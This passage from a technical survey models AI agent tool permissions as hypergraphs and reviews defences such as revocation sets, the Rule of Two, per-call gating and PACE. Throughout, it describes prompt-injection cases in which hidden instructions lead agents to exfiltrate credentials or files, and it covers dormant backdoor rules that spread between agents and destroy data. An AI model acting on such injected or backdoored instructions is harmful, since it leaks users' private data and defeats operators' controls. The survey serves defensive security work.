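A link in a hypergraph can start from several nodes, so it can represent a step that needs several things at once, such as a document and a password. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses hypergraphs to model what AI agents can do with their tools. The nodes are capabilities, such as tools or pieces of information. Each link has a set of requirements $S$ and a set of results $T$. It fires only when every element of $S$ is present, and then it adds every element of $T$.

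The six actions from the planning model of the office assistant become six links.

| Link | Requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| open a file | read_file | file held |
| find a message | search_mail | email held |
| store an attachment | save_attachment, email held | file held |
| publish a file | web_post, file held | leak |
| mail a file | send_mail, file held | leak |
| forward a message | send_mail, email held | leak |

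Suppose the link that publishes a file has a third requirement, a password that the agent can get only through a sixth tool, and that revoking this tool costs 1. Revoking it and send_mail then prevents the leak at a total cost of 5 instead of 6. A graph of tool pairs would not show this saving, because the chain from read_file to web_post would appear open even without the password.

### Computing everything the agent can reach

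The closure of a set $A$, written $\text{cl}(A)$, is everything the agent can eventually reach from $A$. It is the smallest set that contains $A$ and the results of every link whose requirements it contains. A set of tools is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera computes the closure with a standard method:

1. Give each link a counter that starts at its number of requirements.
2. Mark everything in $A$ as reached and put it on a to-do list.
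3. Take an item off the list and lower the counter of every link that requires it by one.
4. If a counter reaches zero, the link fires. Mark its results as reached and put the new ones on the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty.

Here is the calculation for the office after the operator has revoked web_post and send_mail:

| Item taken off the list | Counters that fall | Newly reached |
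|---|---|---|
| read_file | open a file: 1 to 0 | file held |
| search_mail | find a message: 1 to 0 | email held |
| save_attachment | store an attachment: 2 to 1 | nothing |
| file held | publish a file: 2 to 1; mail a file: 2 to 1 | nothing |
| email held | store an attachment: 1 to 0; forward a message: 2 to 1 | nothing |

The list is now empty and the agent has not reached the leak, so the revocation set works. The running time is at most proportional to $n + mk$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, $m$ the number of links and $k$ the largest number of requirements of any link.

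The counters also show what the operator must not give back. All three links that lead to the leak have a counter of 1, meaning each lacks only one item, either web_post or send_mail. Spera calls such items the near-miss frontier and suggests computing this frontier before anyone adds a tool.

In this model, the agent never loses a capability once it has it, and no link requires something to be absent, so removing a tool can never make a safe set unsafe. This doesn't hold in practice if the tool is a safeguard, such as a filter that removes confidential passages before a document goes out. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, acknowledges that the model doesn't directly cover capabilities the agent can lose.

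### Safe separately, unsafe together

Spera's main theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe and still be unsafe together. The proof needs only three nodes, $u_1$, $u_2$ and a forbidden node $f$, and one link from $\{u_1, u_2\}$ to $f$:

$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

This can't happen if every link has a single requirement. If the agent can reach something from the combined set, it can reach it from a single element of that set, and therefore from whichever of the two original sets contains that element.

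Spera presents this as the first formal proof of its kind for systems of capabilities. The mathematics is elementary, and any harmful plan that needs two tools is an example, such as leaking a document, which takes both read_file and web_post. The theorem matters mostly as a warning about testing agents separately. If the office gives read_file to one agent and web_post to another, each agent passes when tested alone, but the two can leak a file as soon as they can exchange text. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) reports this pattern in a model of several cooperating agents. Checking each agent alone from the normal starting state found no violation, but checking every combination found a dangerous pair and a dangerous group of three.

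Testing all pairs isn't enough either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), which studies changes to the software around a language model, describes failures that need three components, even though each component and each pair is safe. In the office, search_mail, save_attachment and web_post can leak an attachment together, but no two of them can.

Such checks are easy to get wrong by hand. Spera's *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) applies the model to a phone company's customer service. An agent that can recognise what a customer wants gains access to billing records. If it can also look up the customer, it gains access to payment data. Having access to both makes a forbidden bulk export of customer accounts possible.

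An agent that starts with only the first two abilities can therefore reach the export. The paper calls this combination safe, even though the closure it prints contains both billing records and payment data. It also calls three agents individually safe, but all three have these two abilities, so each could reach the export alone.

The error comes from looking for the forbidden combination among an agent's starting capabilities instead of in its closure. As a result, the paper lists only two minimal unsafe sets (unsafe sets that become safe if any one element is removed), while its printed rules produce five.

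### How common joint requirements are

Spera examined 900 recorded tool sequences from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench, and found that 42.6% had at least one step that needed several things at once (95% interval 39.4 to 45.8). The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

An automatic rule identified these steps. Annotators agreed well on a 10% sample (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Spera notes that the rule could systematically count too many or too few. The revised paper lists a replication on two other collections as pending. Accounts of where the data came from also conflict, since *Capability Safety as Datalog* attributes the same 42.6% to sessions in the phone company example.

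Spera also compared three ways of planning tool calls on recorded sequences in which parallel calls finished at different times. Among the cases with joint requirements, a fixed workflow started a step before all its requirements were present in 38.2%, and a planner using an ordinary graph did so in 21.4%. The hypergraph planner never did, because it is designed to wait for every requirement.

The 42.6% suggests that a graph of pairs would misrepresent many of the steps an operator has to model. It is not an estimate of how many tool combinations are dangerous, because these sequences come from ordinary tasks.

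### Two theorems that fail

Some of the paper's other theorems are wrong. One concerns how much an agent gains when it receives new capabilities. For an agent that starts with $A$, the gain from adding a set $B$ is

$$f(B) = |\text{cl}(A \cup B)| - |\text{cl}(A)|$$

Spera claims that this function is submodular, which means that adding an element to a set never gains more than adding it to a subset of that set. The paper's three-node example contradicts this. If the agent starts with nothing, adding $u_1$ or $u_2$ alone gains 1, but adding both gains 3, because the agent then also gets $f$. So adding $u_2$ gains 1 if the agent has nothing and 2 if it already has $u_1$.

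The three-node example is a closure system in which the size of the closure isn't submodular. This contradicts the proof, which cites a textbook theorem as showing that the size is submodular in every closure system.

Without submodularity, the paper also loses its guarantee for the greedy method, which repeatedly adds the capability with the largest immediate gain. Spera claims that this method achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Suppose the agent may receive two of four capabilities. A and B each unlock one further item, so each brings a gain of 2. C and D unlock nothing separately but ten items together. The greedy method picks A and B and gains 4, while C and D would gain 12. The greedy method's share of the best gain shrinks toward zero as the number of items that C and D unlock together grows. A program that ranks tools by what each adds alone will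 therefore miss the combinations that the hypergraph is meant to reveal.

In the other faulty theorem, Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if a "no" answer is quick to verify, and a fast method for any coNP-complete problem would prove that P = NP.

But an operator can quickly check whether a set is minimally unsafe. The operator computes the closure of the whole set to confirm that it is unsafe, then computes the closure of each subset formed by removing one element. If all of these subsets are safe, the set is minimally unsafe. This takes four closures for search_mail, save_attachment and web_post, and would take 47 for a set of 46 tools. The problem therefore can't be coNP-complete unless P = NP.

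Deciding whether a set is a minimal hitting set is easy, since it requires only checking that the set shares an element with every set on the list and that none of its elements is superfluous. Spera's proof starts from this problem but wrongly treats it as hard.

The revised version still contains both claims, although it now lists three other topics from the first version as open problems. *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats the coNP claim. The closure algorithm and the three-node proof don't depend on either theorem, so an operator can still use them.

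### What remains hard

Checking a revocation set takes one closure, but finding the cheapest one is difficult. If $A$ is the set of all the agent's tools and $c(x)$ the cost of revoking tool $x$, the operator has to solve

$$\min_{R \subseteq A} \; \sum_{x \in R} c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{leak} \notin \text{cl}(A \setminus R)$$

This problem is NP-hard because it includes the hitting set problem as a special case, in which each harmful plan is a link that requires all the plan's tools and leads to the leak.

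Spera proposes listing all minimal unsafe sets in advance, so that a later check only has to compare a new combination of tools with the list. But the list can be very long. Suppose an action has 20 requirements and either of two tools can meet each of them. The hypergraph needs only 41 links, but there are $2^{20}$, or more than a million, minimal unsafe sets. The smallest revocation set is still easy to find, because the operator can pick any one requirement and revoke both tools that can meet it.

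An operator can avoid listing every minimal harmful plan by using the round-by-round method from plan interdiction, with the closure as a fast planner. When the closure still contains the leak, the program removes the remaining tools one at a time and puts a tool back only if the leak is unreachable without it. The tools left form a minimal harmful plan, which goes on the list for the next round. The worst case is still slow, but with a few dozen tools the list may stay short.

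### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known joint requirement for AI agents. It warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect confidential data and send it out. Willison points to a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, in which instructions hidden in a web page led the agent in Google's programming tool Antigravity to collect login credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser.

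As a hypergraph, the trifecta is one link with three requirements, and the operator can stop it by removing any one of them. Removing an element means revoking every tool that supplies it, so the costs differ. If mail is the only source of untrusted text in the office, they are:

| Element | Tools that supply it | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| untrusted content | search_mail | 3 |
| private data | read_file, search_mail | 7 |
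| external communication | web_post, send_mail | 6 |

A single tool can supply two elements of the trifecta. search_mail brings in both confidential messages and text from strangers, so it completes the trifecta when combined with send_mail, or with web_post once the assistant can open files.

Meta turned the idea into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two (2025). Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision rather than autonomously, for example with a person approving its actions.

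The most common complaint about such rules is that they exclude too much useful work. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. For instance, an agent that answers customers has to read their messages, look up their records and write back. Its operator can't remove any of the three elements, but may be able to narrow one, such as by letting the agent reply only to the address on the customer's record.

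Two properties can also be enough for harm. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files can destroy a project without access to private data. In a hypergraph, this is a separate link with two requirements, and the Rule of Two allows it. An operator should therefore treat the combination the rule forbids as one entry in the list of harmful combinations.

Neither rule works if software checks permissions separately. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a policy that lets an agent read sensitive data or publish externally, but not both. Each permission is on the approved list, so a system that checks them one by one would grant both.

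An operator can add human approval to the requirements of a harmful link instead of removing the link. If approval must come from any two of three managers, a hypergraph can show this as three links, one for each pair. But *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) cautions that diagrams make components look more independent than they are when the same administrator controls several of them. If one account can approve on behalf of all three managers, an attacker needs only that account to get approval.

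### The cut depends on the threat

The table for the trifecta gives a cost of 3, although blocking every harmful plan in the office costs 6. Both numbers are correct because they apply to different threats. The cost is 3 if the only threat is a prompt injection that arrives by mail. Every harmful plan then begins with search_mail, so revoking that tool is enough, and the assistant can still read, publish and send files.

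Removing search_mail doesn't stop a user who wants to leak a document, because this user doesn't need an injected instruction and can ask the assistant to open a file and publish it. A model could also take these steps because it has a harmful aim of its own or because it makes a mistake, as the agents in Lin and colleagues' tests often did.

The hypergraph can represent all these cases with one extra node, "harmful instruction", which every link to the leak requires. For a prompt injection by mail, the agent reaches this node only through search_mail. For a malicious user or a misguided model, the node is present from the start. A mistake needs no instruction, but it has the same effect on the calculation as if the node were present from the start.

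| Threat | Cheapest revocation set | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| injection through mail only | search_mail | 3 |
| injection through mail or files | web_post, send_mail | 6 |
| malicious user, harmful aim or mistake of the model | web_post, send_mail | 6 |

An operator can easily overlook an outsider's instructions that are already in the company's folders. If the assistant has been saving attachments for months, some may contain such instructions, and read_file would still pass them to the assistant after the operator has revoked search_mail. An operator who revokes only search_mail has to be sure that every other source of text is free of them.

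### Compromise that spreads between agents

Hidden instructions of this kind can also spread. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers a company with many agents in which a dormant rule waits for a trigger and then makes the agents destroy data. Large-scale damage requires six conditions, whichever way the rule spreads:

- The malicious rule is present in an agent.
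- It survives until someone needs it.
- Something the agent reads activates it.
- The agent has the authority to act.
- A valuable target lies within that authority.
- Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage.

In addition, the attack has to reach many agents, and Matsuoka distinguishes three routes:

| Route | Additional requirements |
|---|---|
| built in before release | many agents receive a compromised model or add-on ($R_I$), and the trigger reaches them ($R_T$) |
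| planted after release | the rule gets into the memory or settings of many agents ($R_S$), and the trigger reaches them ($R_T$) |
| passed between agents | compromised agents pass the rule or its trigger on to others ($R_P$) |

Preventing any one of the six common conditions stops all three routes. If the operator can't guarantee any of these, the smallest alternatives are $\{R_T, R_P\}$ and $\{R_I, R_S, R_P\}$. The two-control option blocks the spread of triggers, which closes the first two routes, and isolates the agents from one another, which closes the last. If triggers can't be kept out, for instance because agents have to read mail from strangers, the operator needs the three-control option, which consists of checking models and add-ons before use, restricting what can enter the agents' memory, and isolating the agents.

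Matsuoka doesn't account for how much each control disrupts the agents' work, so three controls that disrupt it only slightly could be a better choice than one that makes the agents useless.

The controls also differ in how well an operator can enforce them. Someone would have to judge the meaning or origin of everything in the model and its memory to prove that no malicious rule is present. Limits on authority are more reliable because software outside the model can enforce them. Backups that the agents can't alter are also more reliable, but they don't prevent the first deletion and only keep it from becoming a lasting loss across the company.

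Matsuoka found experiments or incidents for the individual parts of this scenario, but no case of the whole sequence that had been publicly documented by 5 August 2026. The analysis is therefore a guide to which controls would be sufficient, but it doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is.

For the route between agents, the operator may not need to close every connection. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups, networked agents and more isolated ones. Each row shows how many agents of each group one compromised agent compromises, on average, before someone removes it:

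$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

Within each group, a compromised agent compromises less than one other agent on average, so the spread would die out if the groups were separate. But the groups keep reinfecting each other. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, which gives the long-run growth factor per generation, is 1.092, and a value above 1 means the compromise is expected to grow. In Matsuoka's second scenario, isolating messages, checking imported data and removing compromised agents faster lower the eigenvalue to 0.381, although none of the matrix's four numbers falls to zero.

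Cutting only some routes can stop a compromise from spreading, but preventing a leak requires cutting every route. The calculation covers only what agents pass to one another, so a compromised update that reaches every agent at once needs a separate control.

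## Choosing tools for each task: keeping the agent useful

So far, the operator has chosen which tools to revoke by finding the lowest total cost. But that choice can still stop the assistant from doing the task the company needs most. For example, revoking web_post and send_mail has a total cost of 6 units, but it leaves the assistant unable to answer any email.

The operator can add a second condition to prevent this. Every harmful plan must lose at least one tool, and every required task must keep at least one complete plan, meaning a set of tools that is enough to do the task. The hitting set problem becomes

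$$\min_{R} \sum_{x \in R} c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} R \cap P \neq \varnothing & \text{for every harmful plan } P \\ R \cap Q = \varnothing & \text{for at least one complete plan } Q \text{ of each required task} \end{cases}$$

An Active Directory administrator who refuses a removal protects one particular right. Requiring that the agent can still do a task leaves the operator more freedom, because they may revoke some of the task's tools as long as the agent has another way to do it.

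### Cuts that keep a path open

*On the Connectivity Preserving Minimum Cut Problem* (Duan and Xu, 2013) studies the graph version, which is to find the minimum-weight cut that separates a start $s$ from a target $t$ while keeping $s$ connected to a partner node $g$. For an agent, $g$ is the state in which it has completed the required task.

In the first version of the office assistant, where send_mail can only forward messages, the minimum cut revokes search_mail and web_post, with a total weight of 5. If the staff need the assistant to find messages, state $M$ has to stay reachable. The minimum-weight cut that keeps $M$ reachable revokes web_post and send_mail, with a total weight of 6.

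For directed graphs such as an agent's, Duan (2026), in *Directed Reachability-Preserving Minimum Edge Cut*, proved that the lowest cost is

$$\min_{Q:\; s \to g} f(Q)$$

where $Q$ can be any path from $s$ to $g$ that avoids $t$, and $f(Q)$ is the cost of the minimum cut that separates every state on $Q$ from $t$. Once the operator has decided which path to keep, the rest is an ordinary minimum cut. Suppose the staff need the assistant to obtain the text of files. Keeping read_file for this costs 5, since the minimum cut leaves it in place anyway. Keeping the route through search_mail and save_attachment costs 6, so the operator should keep read_file.

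The problem is hard because a large graph can contain too many paths to try. Duan proved that it is NP-hard even in graphs that have no cycles and can be drawn without crossing arcs. In *Modeling DDoS Attacks by Generalized Minimum Cut Problems*, Duan, Jafarian and colleagues (2014) had already shown that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a solution within $c \log n$ times the minimum, where $n$ is the number of nodes and $c$ is a certain constant. Duan's approximation guarantees a solution within a factor proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ of the minimum.

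Restricting the search to small cuts can still leave many cuts to check. *Connectivity-Preserving Important Separators* (Kenig, 2025) shows how to list all the relevant small cuts when connections have no direction. In directed graphs, however, even the number of relevant two-node cuts can grow without limit as the graph grows.

An agent's operator may not need a general method. If there are only three known ways to do a task, three minimum-cut calculations are enough. When one tool opens several arcs, the operator can choose a complete plan for each task, mark the tools in those plans as irremovable, and solve the hitting set problem for the remaining tools.

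### When no removal works

Removing whole tools cannot satisfy both conditions when every complete plan for a required task includes all the tools of some harmful plan.

To prove this, suppose that a revocation set $R$ did work. It would revoke no tool in at least one complete plan $Q$. But $Q$ contains all the tools of a harmful plan $P$, so $R$ would revoke no tool in $P$ either, and the agent could still do harm.

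The office assistant is in this position when it has to answer mail. It needs search_mail to find the message and send_mail to reply, and these two tools are enough to carry out a harmful plan.

With a single required task, the operator can keep the task possible and block every harmful plan exactly when some complete plan for the task contains no harmful plan. The operator can then revoke every tool outside that complete plan, which removes at least one tool from each harmful plan. With several tasks, the operator has to find one complete plan for each task such that the chosen plans together contain no harmful plan. For example, summarising contracts needs only read_file and publishing announcements needs only web_post, but an assistant that must do both has the tools to publish a contract.

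With several tasks, even deciding whether an acceptable revocation set exists is NP-complete. A logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C" can be encoded as a revocation problem. Each variable gets two tools, one for "true" and one for "false", and the two together form a harmful plan. Each clause is a task that any one of its three tools can do. An acceptable revocation set exists exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause, and deciding this is a classic NP-complete problem.

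The office could avoid the conflict between contracts and announcements by running two sessions with different tools. As with two separate agents, this works only if nothing confidential passes between the sessions, for example through saved notes.

### Splitting a tool into narrower permissions

Separate sessions can't help with answering mail, because that task needs both tools. The operator has to split send_mail into internal and external sending instead. Suppose internal sending provides 3 of send_mail's 4 units of value, and external sending provides 1.

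In the version where send_mail can also send files, the harmful plans are now:

- read_file, web_post
- read_file, external sending
- search_mail, external sending
- search_mail, save_attachment, web_post

Revoking web_post and external sending blocks all four plans at a total cost of 3, and the assistant can still find and answer a colleague's message. No set with a lower total cost blocks all four. Blocking the plan that uses read_file and web_post costs at least 2, and blocking the one that uses search_mail and external sending costs at least 1. These two plans share no tools, so blocking both costs at least 3.

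If the message comes from a customer, the agent must be able to send email externally to reply, so the tools for the task are again enough to carry out a whole harmful plan. Limiting replies to the sender's address wouldn't stop a prompt injection sent by email, since the sender may be the attacker.

How far an operator can split a tool depends on the permissions the service offers. Many services use OAuth, a standard through which users grant a program limited access to their accounts. Each permission, called a scope, covers certain functions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the published scopes of Google and Microsoft. Google lists the scopes that authorise each function of 517 interfaces, and any one of the scopes listed for a function is enough to use it.

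There may be no narrowest scope for the operator to pick. The study describes two Microsoft permissions that are each sufficient for a task, but each allows something the other doesn't, and Microsoft gives both the same privilege level. Given a list of harmful plans, the operator could pick the permission that completes fewer of them.

Even fine-grained scopes can't express a restriction that depends on the task, such as paying only the account named on a particular invoice. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a type of action, such as starting a bank transfer, while the user's task implies a specific transfer to a specific recipient. The paper proposes PAUTH, which authorises the specific operations that a request implies. In tests on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, and on a separate agent system, PAUTH allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack.

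Offering a narrower permission isn't enough if the broad one stays available. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents in eight domains and found that they often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have done the job. They did so even more after the weaker tool failed temporarily, and in those cases instructions in the prompt helped only a little. So when the office adds an internal mail tool, it also has to revoke external sending.

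### Showing a tool only when the task needs it

An operator can also let software choose the tools for each task. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposes risk-aware causal gating, which makes this choice again before every step. Each tool has preconditions and effects, as in planning, plus a cost and a risk level. A risky tool also has authorisation conditions, such as "the recipient is confirmed". Before each step, the program does the following:

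1. If the agent has reached the goal, show no tools.
2. Otherwise, find the sequence of tools that leads to the goal with the lowest score.
3. From this sequence, take the tools that the agent can use now.
4. Hide every medium- or high-risk tool whose authorisation conditions aren't met.
5. If no tool is left, show the lowest-risk tool that can establish a missing condition. If no trusted tool can do so, ask for outside help.

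The score of a sequence $\pi$ is

$$\sum_{i \in \pi} c_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \pi} \text{risk}_i$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of tool $i$, and its risk is 0, 1 or 4 for low, medium or high. A larger $\lambda$ makes the program accept a longer sequence to avoid a risky tool.

Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent first gets tools for finding and reading the email, then one for writing a draft. It gets the sending tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. The text of an email must never count as this confirmation, because an attacker could then write it into the message.

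The test used a registry of about 100 simulated tools for calendars, mail and files. It included 102 ordinary tasks and 80 in which a risky tool looked useful but the agent was not yet authorised to use it. Each of these 80 tasks came with three differently worded injections, making 240 attacks. The simulated agent obeyed an injected instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool.

| Tools shown to the agent | Attack success | Tasks completed | Risky tools visible per step |
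|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 100% | 26 |
| ten best keyword matches | 100% | 100% | 2.66 |
| all that the agent can use now | 75% | 100% | 1.51 |
| next tool on the shortest path to the goal | 25% | 100% | 0.20 |
| risk-aware gating, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0% | 89% | 0.15 |
| risk-aware gating, $\lambda = 2$ | 0% | 100% | 0.18 |

If $\lambda$ is too small, the program picks a short sequence that includes a risky tool, then hides the tool because the agent has no authorisation for it. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, this blocked half of the tasks that required an authorised risky action.

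The pattern was the same in tests with seven real language models. Showing the next tool on the shortest path let 25% of attacks succeed with every model, while gating with $\lambda = 2$ let none succeed. All the models completed the tasks that required authorisation. When the attacker could forge the authorisation, 25% of attacks also succeeded with gating.

The figures are identical because the researchers built a risky shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks, or 25%. They also wrote the tools, tasks and attacks themselves instead of using an independent benchmark. The results therefore confirm that hiding a tool prevents its use, but they give little idea of how many tasks a real office would lose.

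Gating also can't rule out a leak when a task needs both search_mail and send_mail. By the time send_mail becomes available, the agent has already read the message, and an injected instruction in it may lead the agent to include confidential text in the reply. The guarantee explicitly excludes bad arguments to an authorised tool. Gating does shorten the time in which the two tools can do harm together.

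### Checking the whole combination at the start

Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, check all the tools of a session together before the agent starts. In their system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, every tool carries a security policy. The program combines the policies into one for the whole session:

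| Part of the policy | Value for the session |
|---|---|
| sensitivity of the data (public, internal, confidential, restricted) | the highest of any tool |
| ban on sending data outside | applies if any tool has it |
| level of each security control (allow, restrict, deny) | the strictest of any tool |
| permitted network zones | only those that all tools share |
| maximum length of the session | the shortest of any tool |

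The program rejects a combination if the tools share no network zone, or if one tool handles confidential data and another can send data outside. It also rejects tools that can send data outside if the session involves non-public data and a control on the company's boundary is set to "deny". By default, all tools must also have the same sensitivity level, but an alternative mode drops this requirement.

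Adding a tool can only make the combined policy stricter, so a rejected combination stays rejected no matter how many tools the operator adds. Here too, some conflicts appear only when three tools are combined. If one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

After this check, a second part of the system tracks the data during the run. If the agent has read data that must stay inside the company and then tries to use an outgoing tool, the system ends the session.

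Schneider and colleagues applied the first check to every combination of 16 policies, which covered 32 tools:

| Combinations | Rejected in the default mode | Rejected in the alternative mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 groups of three | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These percentages don't measure safety or usefulness. The researchers didn't run attacks, count completed tasks or compare the system with other defences. They illustrated the second part with three example sessions. They acknowledge that the rejection rates depend on how the 16 policies are spread across the sensitivity levels.

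What an agent can do depends heavily on how a company writes its policies. The catalogue's mail policy covers internal data, allows outgoing mail and sets a boundary control to "deny", so it conflicts with every other policy there. Under the rules as printed, the mail tool would fail the check even on its own. An office with these policies couldn't let its assistant read files and send mail in the same session.

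Splitting the mail tool would help here too. If the office had a separate tool for internal addresses and classified it as confidential and internal-only, like its file and mailbox tools, the system would accept all of them together. The operator has to find this solution, because the program only reports which policy caused the rejection and doesn't search for the least disruptive change.

Schneider and colleagues defend strict rules by arguing that if the system blocks legitimate work, someone notices and can correct the policy, but nobody can undo a leak.

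### When the same tools are safe or harmful

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that users would put up with such rules. In their example, a programmer asks an agent to copy a settings file into a new project and later to publish the project on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The agent should do both if the file contains only harmless settings, but if the file contains a secret key, publishing it leaks the key. Adam and colleagues observed this leak with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

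The harmful plan and the legitimate task use the same tools, so this is the limiting case again. A fixed rule either allows the leak or blocks the legitimate task too. Adam and colleagues argue that only a blanket restriction, such as cutting off the network, would prevent the leak, and that users are sure to switch it off quickly. They give no measurements of how often users do this. If they are right, the case for strict rules is weaker, because a restriction can't prevent leaks once users have switched it off.

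Their alternative sets new limits for every tool call. A program first analyses the tool's code to find out whether the tool can write files or use the network. Small sandboxes (barriers that check what code does) then enforce the limits for the current call. In the GitHub example, the sandbox can hide the settings file while the agent publishes the rest of the project. This in effect splits a permission at the moment of use, when it is clear which data the call involves.

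Adam and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from three scenarios, each with a wanted and an unwanted version. One was the GitHub example, and the other two involved a file saved in the wrong folder and a tool that secretly reported its use over the network.

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| one sandbox with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
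| code analysis only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| code analysis and a sandbox for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three scenarios are enough to illustrate the argument but not to estimate how often fixed rules fail. The experiment also assumed a perfect source that gave the prototype the right policy for each request. In practice, someone or something has to recognise, for example, that a file contains a secret key, and the experiment didn't test this.

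### How much usefulness restrictions cost

Other studies have measured the loss on larger sets of tasks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) derives a list of permitted tools from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. On AgentDojo, this list alone prevented about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But at least 15% of the legitimate tasks needed a tool that was missing from the list.

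A simpler filter included with AgentDojo, in which a language model selects the tools, did better on usefulness. The agent completed no fewer tasks with the filter than without it, and attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time. This suggests that choosing tools for each task can leave an agent almost as useful, although a language model's selection doesn't guarantee that it will block at least one step of every harmful plan.

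Restricting what a tool call may contain can also make an agent less useful. *AGENTCAP* (2026) uses AgentDojo and GPT-4o, an old model, to compare two systems that impose such restrictions. Progent often permits only the values predicted from the request, such as a particular recipient. AGENTCAP also permits a value if trusted information supports it. When there was no attack, agents completed 68.0% of the tasks with Progent and 78.4% with AGENTCAP.

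*APPA* (2026), which controls where an agent's data may flow, blocked all 720 attacks in one test, but at a higher price:

| System and test | Attack success without and with the system | Tasks completed without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| *AGENTCAP*, GPT-4o, under attack | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| *AGENTCAP*, GPT-5.4, under attack | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| *APPA*, three models | 30.0–39.5%, 0% | 90.0–92.5%, 64.2–76.7% |

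The two systems faced different tests, so the table doesn't show which is better. Both make decisions at each call, as *PACE* does, and a revocation set fixed in advance could reduce the agent's usefulness more. Usefulness also depends on what happens after a refusal. AGENTCAP gives the agent the reason, so it can look for a permitted way to finish the task. APPA suggests remedies, and when the researchers removed these on a second benchmark, agents completed only 35% of the tasks.

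The benefit of a restriction also depends on the model. The study that found the 15% loss replayed recorded sessions of an older agent, in which 45.7% of attacks succeeded. With no defence in place, a newer agent ignored the injected instruction in all 20 runs of a live trial. For such an agent, a restriction might block more legitimate tasks than attacks of this kind, though the trial was too limited to rule out rarer failures or failures under stronger attacks.

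The 15% loss also shows how hard it is to list the required tasks and their tools in advance. Adam and colleagues mention a user who tells an agent to do whatever tasks are in the user's mail. Nobody can know which tools this request needs until the agent has opened the mail, and by then it may also have read an attacker's instructions.

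## PACE: computing a cut before every tool call

An operator who can't predict which tools a request will need can still judge each tool call when the agent proposes it. By then, the operator's software has access to the user's request, what the agent has read and what the call would do. Before every call, *PACE*, a defence by Fengpeng Li and colleagues, computes a minimum cut between dangerous data and the call's effect. It separately checks whether the user's request authorises that effect.

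### What inspecting a tool can't settle

Li and colleagues begin with the limits of inspecting tools in advance. They give the example of a mail add-on that contains code to send whatever text it receives and written instructions for what text the language model should supply. The instructions prescribe a fixed template in the harmless version, but tell the model to copy a password it has seen in a malicious one. Both versions have the same code, so inspecting the code can't distinguish them.

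Their theorem generalises this. Suppose an inspection gives the same verdict on a safe version of a tool and a leaking one, and an attacker can create a situation in which the leaking version leaks more than the operator tolerates. Then no sound rule based on that verdict can exempt the tool from later checks, because the exemption would also apply to the leaking version.

Having the inspection read the instructions too helps only if it notices that the two versions differ in meaning. The theorem doesn't cover inspections that can tell the versions apart, or a tool whose code fixes its own inputs without using a secret.

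Revoking tools in advance can still prevent leaks, because an agent can't leak anything through a tool it doesn't have. The theorem concerns the tools that remain. Even if a scanner finds nothing wrong with send_mail, that doesn't justify leaving its calls unchecked.

### The graph of a single call

Suppose a user asks the office assistant to forward Dana's message to the company's accountant, and types in the accountant's address. The assistant finds the message with search_mail and proposes a call to send_mail with two arguments, the address and the text.

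PACE holds the call and adds it to a graph of the run so far. The nodes are tool calls, their effects, pieces of data, and resources such as files. An arc leads from each argument to the proposed call, and another from the call to its effect. After a call runs, PACE adds arcs from it to whatever the tool returned or wrote. PACE links calls by comparing each new argument with the values it has recorded, so if the text to be sent matches Dana's message, the two share a node.

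Paths can start from two kinds of source:

- untrusted text, which includes web pages, stored memories, tool descriptions and everything that tools return
- protected data, such as passwords, personal data and source code

If a fixed rule classes the proposed call as unsafe, the target is the call's effect. Otherwise, there is no target and nothing to cut. In the example, one path leads from Dana's message through the text argument to the outgoing mail. No such path runs through the address, because it comes from the user's own request.

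The capacity of an arc $e$ is

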